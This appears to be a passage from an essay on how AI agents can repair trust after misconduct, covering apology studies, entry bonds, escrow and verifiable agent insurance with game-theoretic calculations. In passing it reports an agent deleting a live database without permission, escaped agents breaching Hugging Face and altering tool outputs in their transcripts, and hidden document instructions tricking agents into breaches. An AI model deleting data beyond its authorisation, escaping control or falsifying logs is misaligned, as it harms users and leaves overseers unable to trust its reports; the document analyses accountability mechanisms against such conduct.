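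In 2023 Harland and colleagues proposed a method called act-assess-apologise, which covers all three abilities. As Ufeoshi and colleagues describe it, the agent identifies its undesirable behaviour, apologises, and adjusts its later actions to the user's preferences. The user has to keep dealing with the agent to see whether its actions match its apology.

People seem to forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other. Turel and Cui (2026) compared apologies from AI systems and from people after errors, and OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a vendor's summary of that work, gives some of the results. The weight people put on advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it, fell by 0.45 for AI advisers and 0.34 for human ones. A simple apology from the AI was often not enough and could do harm. Apologies that blamed outside causes worked better, especially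 on objective tasks. This is a problem for repairing trust, because a faulty system can blame outside causes as easily as a sound one.

Explaining a mistake may do more than expressing regret. In an online experiment reported by TU Dortmund, 261 participants used a conversational agent that failed. Apologies and follow-up questions restored trust about as well as explanations of the system's decision, but people who received explanations went on using the agent more. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared rote, empathetic and explanatory apologies from chatbots and found that 162 online workers generally preferred explanations. They favoured empathy when the chatbot had shown bias, and had no clear preference when it had invented facts. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything, so a preference for explanations helps honest systems only when people can check them.

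Generated words take little effort, which also affects people who use AI to write their own apologies. *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* (Lee, 2026) describes, in Korean, two experiments that Cao and Li published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in October 2026. In one, 546 people, mostly Chinese students aged 18 to 24, played a course instructor and read a student's apology. In the other, 561 people read a thank-you letter to a teacher. Each message carried a clear sign of AI involvement, an ambiguous sign or none.

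Signs of AI made both apologies and thanks seem less sincere, and clearer signs had a larger effect. The sign accounted for about 14% of the variation in sincerity ratings that other factors left unexplained for apologies, and about 9% for thanks. Participants who first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of a later message with no sign of AI, and this suspicion made it seem less sincere. Apologies that take little effort may therefore make those that took effort seem less sincere. However, the participants were playing roles and didn't know the senders.

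People may also be slower to suspect AI than this suggests. Lee describes an experiment by Zhu and Molnar in which 647 Americans judged the sender of a message. Those who heard nothing about AI formed about as good an impression as those who believed a person had written it, although 46% had used AI for their own messages in the previous two weeks. Being told that the sender might have used AI changed little, but being told that the sender had used it made the impression much worse.

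The amount of AI help matters too. In a workplace study by Glikson and Asscher, *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (2023), an apology seemed just as authentic when the sender had used only one of the three AI tools available. These results fit the idea that recipients value an apology less when they learn how little effort it took. An agent that apologises under its own name can't avoid this effect. A warm tone only partly changes this. Among the 464 participants in *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness*, apologies attributed to AI seemed less sincere than those attributed to people, and warmth enhanced the human ones.

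### What an agent could give up

If apologizing takes an agent almost no effort, it has to offer something besides words. The table compares six options. Its last column matters more for software than for people, because a program can abandon one account and open another in seconds.

| What the agent offers | Who bears the loss | Could a repeat offender pay as cheaply? | Can the other side verify it? | Does a new identity escape it? |
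|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from its own budget | Whoever funds the budget | Yes, unless the price exceeds the gain from defecting | Yes, when the money arrives | Yes, by leaving before it pays |
| A bond posted beforehand | The operator or another firm that posted it | No, since only offenders lose it | Yes, if a neutral party holds it | No, if every identity needs one |
| A lasting identity with a record | The owner, through lost business | No, if a good record earns better treatment | Only as far as it trusts the record keeper | Yes, unless newcomers start on worse terms |
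| Worse terms for a set number of rounds | The owner | Yes, if the agent can leave partway | Yes, move by move | Yes, unless newcomers face the same terms |
| Evidence of the cause and the fix | The operator, who pays for logs and repairs | No, if the fix removes the means to offend | Yes, if someone independent signed the logs | Yes, if the fix covers only the old identity |
| Payment by the owner | The owner | Yes, if it is smaller than the owner's gain | Yes, when the money arrives | No, if the victim can identify the owner |

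Payment from a budget is the easiest cost to arrange. Ufeoshi and colleagues tested a version of this and found that paid apologies did not reliably bring cooperation. The main weakness of such payments is that the agent makes them after the offence, so one that plans to disappear never pays.

A record deters misconduct only if abandoning it leaves the agent worse off. If strangers trust every newcomer at once, an agent can abandon a bad record and start a new partnership worth as much as the old one. The record also has to follow whoever controls the agent's behaviour, because an owner can change the model or its instructions and keep the same name. Pal and colleagues found that one added sentence turned three models from cooperation to almost constant defection.

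In contrite tit-for-tat, an offender does penance by accepting worse terms, and newcomers need a matching rule so that offenders can't escape penance by changing their names. Suppose that in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, every new identity must cooperate for one round while its established partner defects. An agent that then defects once and changes its name, over and over, earns −1 and 2 in turn, or 0.5 a round on average, while a steady cooperator earns 1. If an offender who stays must do two rounds of penance and a newcomer only one, the offender will change its name. The rule also penalizes honest newcomers. Each earns −1 instead of 1 in the entry round while the partner earns 2 instead of 1, so the pair loses a point every time someone joins.

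Evidence of a fix differs from the other offers because a fix can change what the agent is able to do. The next prompt may undo a promise like "I will never delete anything without asking." If the owner removes the agent's permission to delete, the agent can't repeat the offence through that route, and the victim can have someone test this. Railway's delay on deletions worked this way. It protected customers from both careless and malicious agents, so nobody needed to judge whether Cursor's confession was sincere.

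### How large an entry bond must be

If an agent can defect, drop its identity and return without penalty, it can exploit a new partner every time. With b = 2 and c = 1, it finds a trusting partner in every round, collects 2 points, and leaves before anyone can retaliate. An agent that cooperates earns b − c, or 1 point a round. Because the exploiter never meets the same partner twice, neither tit-for-tat nor a required apology can deter it, however many points the apology would make it give up.

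Now suppose that every new identity must deposit a bond B with a neutral party, which pays the bond to the victim if the agent defects and leaves. The exploiter earns b − B from each identity. Cooperating is better when

b − B < b − c, or B > c.

A bond, like an apology price, must exceed the gain from one defection. An honest agent gets its bond back when it leaves, so it loses only the use of the money in the meantime. This is an advantage over an apology price, which honest agents pay whenever they make a mistake.

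An apology price and a deposit can work together. The models of agreements assumed that someone could collect the penalty δ, and a deposit makes this possible by collecting it in advance. The apology price should then lie between c and the deposit. An exploiter will choose the cheaper of paying for an apology and losing the deposit, so both must exceed c.

The bond must also stay locked until the partner has had time to check the last move. Otherwise the agent would withdraw the money, defect and leave. Software can also run in many copies, so if one bond of 1.5 covers five partners, the agent can defect on all five in the same round, gain 5 points and lose only the 1.5 bond. The bond must therefore grow with the number of partners an agent could cheat before anyone stops it.

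### Bonds and escrow for real agents

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have built a bond scheme for AI agents. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, put the money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and releases funds by fixed rules. The scheme works in five steps:

1. The provider of the agent registers a promise, for example that an e-mail assistant will write only to listed addresses. It fixes a payout for each breach and deposits a reserve. It can't alter the promise afterwards.
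2. While the agent works, software records its tool calls and any permissions. After each record, the software signs a digital fingerprint of the log so far and sends it to the user.
3. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and posts a bond.
4. The provider has three days to hand the full log to an independent verifier. If the log is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, the provider loses.
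5. If the verifier finds a breach, the contract pays the user and returns the user's bond. If not, the provider receives that bond.

The fingerprints exist because an agent's own account is poor evidence. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, into how escaped agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents had looked for ways to tamper with their transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, they had altered what their tools returned. Cursor's confession may well have been accurate, but Crane would have had more reason to believe it if it had matched a log that Cursor could not edit.

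Hua and colleagues tested the verifier on three benchmarks of agent behaviour. It detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. After they changed the agents' software to record authorisations and security-related actions in a structured form, the share rose to 79.8%. The false-positive rates were 6.7% and 7.4% respectively.

These figures show how far imperfect checking raises the bond. If a verifier catches a share q of defections and wrongly flags a share f of honest rounds, the exploiter earns b − qB and the honest agent earns b − c − fB. The bond now deters defection when

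B > c/(q − f).

The table applies this to a donation game with c = 1, assuming that the benchmark rates hold in every round and that partners have every round checked.

| Checking | Defections caught | Honest rounds wrongly flagged | Smallest bond that deters | Honest agent's loss per round at that bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | none | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ordinary records | 63.6% | 6.7% | 1.76 | 0.12 |
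| Structured records | 79.8% | 7.4% | 1.38 | 0.10 |

With b = 2, the verifier's mistakes would reduce an honest agent's earnings from cooperation by 10–12%. Better records shrink the bond by about a fifth but hardly reduce this loss, because they also bring slightly more false alarms.

A fixed payout suits a promise that an agent either keeps or breaks, but when damage varies, the contract has to measure it. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes such a contract. Before an agent acts, its operator or an outside guarantor locks up a bond, and the contract names the resource the agent may change, the recovery procedure, the losses covered and the payout rule. If something goes wrong, the recovery procedure runs and produces a signed record of what it restored, and the bond covers only the remaining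 loss. The bond must be large enough for all open claims plus the largest possible payout on the new action, so that one deposit can cover several victims.

The contract ranks evidence by who signed it. The strongest evidence is the kind anyone can recompute from public data, followed by records signed by the infrastructure provider, such as the database host. Records signed only by the operator's own software go to an arbitrator, and the claimant's own story counts least. In tests with a simulated database, bonds cut uncompensated harm by about 50% (±13 percentage points) compared with permission checks and local recovery alone. An ordinary escrow account controlled by one company did exactly as well. The gain came from setting money aside under a clear rule, and the blockchain matters only when the parties don't trust any one company to hold the money.

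Neither scheme would have settled the PocketOS case easily. One of the rules Hua and colleagues implement forbids destructive actions without permission, and a log would have contained no approval for the deletion. But the agent made the deletion through a web request to Railway, and a rule that looked only for a tool with "delete" in its name might have missed it. Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, a contract for work in the test environment would have excluded damage outside it, so the bond would have paid nothing for the damage to the live database, the worst part of the mistake. The design also excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and harm to reputation, because nobody can put a reliable limit on those losses in advance.

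Escrow for purchases has the more modest aim of leaving the seller little to gain by cheating. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026), a draft specification by staff of the company XDC AI, describes how a buyer's agent could place a time-limited hold on money. The seller collects the money after delivery, and otherwise the buyer gets a refund. Travel bookings are the running example, because the service often comes long after the order. A seller that fails to deliver and disappears gets nothing, so the buyer doesn't need an apology from it.

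AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, records what a user has authorised. According to *Quantifying Trust* (2026), these records do not themselves define escrow, collateral, reimbursement or dispute resolution, which the paper assigns to a separate standard called ARS. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes AP2 as supporting escrow and examines a design that goes further, in which a third agent judges the goods before the seller is paid. The buyer then has to trust this evaluator, but a seller could bribe it, secretly run it, or flood the pool of evaluators with false identities. The evaluator therefore needs a bond or a track record of its own.

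### Whether an agent can bear a cost

Critics can object that a program has nothing of its own to lose. *Beyond bullshit* goes furthest, arguing that chatbots only echo what people say and lack the moral agency that a serious apology requires. Chatbots may lack moral agency, but an apology can be costly without it. In the evolutionary models of apology, costly strategies earn less and other players stop copying them, even though no player feels a loss.

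The people who choose an agent's policy do the same job for AI. An owner who loses a bond can tighten the agent's instructions, take away permissions or switch to another model. A developer can subtract a penalty for each defection from the reward in training, so that the finished model tends to avoid defecting even if it gains and loses nothing once in use. A partner can see the owner's loss when a bond changes hands, but can't see what happened in training.

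This answer fails when the losses don't reach anyone who can change the agent. In the experiments by Ufeoshi and colleagues, for example, payments had no effect on any later score. An owner with a large business may also treat the loss of a small bond as a running expense, so the bond has to exceed what the owner gains, not just the gains in the agent's account.

A bond can also show how careful an agent's owner is. In the model of *Resourced Authority* (2026), the company that deploys an agent loses its bond in proportion to verified harm. Suppose two companies each gain 5 from running an agent, and the bond is 100. One company's agent causes enough harm to forfeit the whole bond 1% of the time, and the other's does so 10% of the time. Their expected losses are 1 and 10, so only the first company gains by posting the bond. A partner who sees the bond can therefore tell that the company is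 the careful one without inspecting its agent.

The same model caps a company's liability at the amount of the bond while the agent acts within its authorisation, and makes liability unlimited when it does not. The cap gives companies a reason to join, but the victim bears any harm above it. Contracts for commercial AI services already set lower caps. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Under such a cap, a customer who pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, however much data an agent destroyed.

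*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes three ways of assigning the loss. The person who created or operates the agent can be liable, insurers can pay and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, or the agent can post a stake in cryptocurrency. Insurance preserves the incentive to be careful only if premiums depend on the agent's record, as the paper proposes, because with a flat premium a careless owner would pay no more than a careful one. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time instead of money, but leaves the details to later work.

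Giving agents their own money carries risks that a deposit from the owner avoids. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that such access makes new kinds of harm possible, which it groups under autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. In one example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. A bond protects a partner equally whether the agent or its owner posted it, but anonymous funds would make it harder to find the owner when the bond runs out.

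### Agents that pay whenever someone accuses them

An agent trained to apologise and pay quickly is a target for people who invent grievances. Requiring claimants to post a bond, which they lose if their claim is rejected, deters some of them. If a baseless claim succeeds with probability f and pays P, it is unprofitable on average when the bond exceeds fP/(1 − f). At the false-positive rates that Hua and colleagues measured, a bond of 7–8% of the payout would be enough.

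That calculation assumes claimants file at random. Since the verifier always returns the same verdict on the same log, someone who learns which harmless actions trigger a false alarm can file claims only on those, and a refundable bond will not stop them. A user can also trick the agent into a real breach, for instance by hiding instructions in a document it reads. Hua and colleagues hold the provider responsible for such a breach, arguing that an agent should keep its promises whatever input a user gives it.

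Tricking the agent is profitable only if the payout exceeds the harm. Payouts therefore need a ceiling at the victim's actual loss, which is b in a donation game. Paying b for every proven defection still discourages defection as long as

q − f > c/b.

When b is twice c, the share of defections caught must exceed the share of honest rounds flagged by more than 50 percentage points. In tests by Hua and colleagues, the gap was 57 points with ordinary records and 72 with structured ones. When cooperation is worth less, or records are worse, the penalty has to be larger than the loss. Nobody should receive the amount above the loss. In *Resourced Authority*, offenders forfeit the bond, but the accuser does not profit from it and only someone with confirmed harm receives compensation. Bindschaedler and colleagues' rule of repairing first has a similar effect, because a claimant whose database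 is intact has no remaining loss to claim.

Someone still has to check the claims. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme, a claimant posts a bond, and anyone can challenge the claim by posting another. The challenger wins the claimant's bond if the claim is false and loses their own if it is true. If both bonds are 10 points and inspecting the evidence costs 0.1, a challenger can expect to profit only if they are more than 50.5% sure that the claim is false. If the bonds are 1 point and inspection costs 0.5, they must be more than 75% sure. If inspection costs as much as the bond, even a challenger who is certain can't profit.

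Agents that make thousands of small trades will have many disputes of this last kind. In those disputes, a victim can't do much better than generous tit-for-tat. The bond is worth its expense only on larger exchanges.
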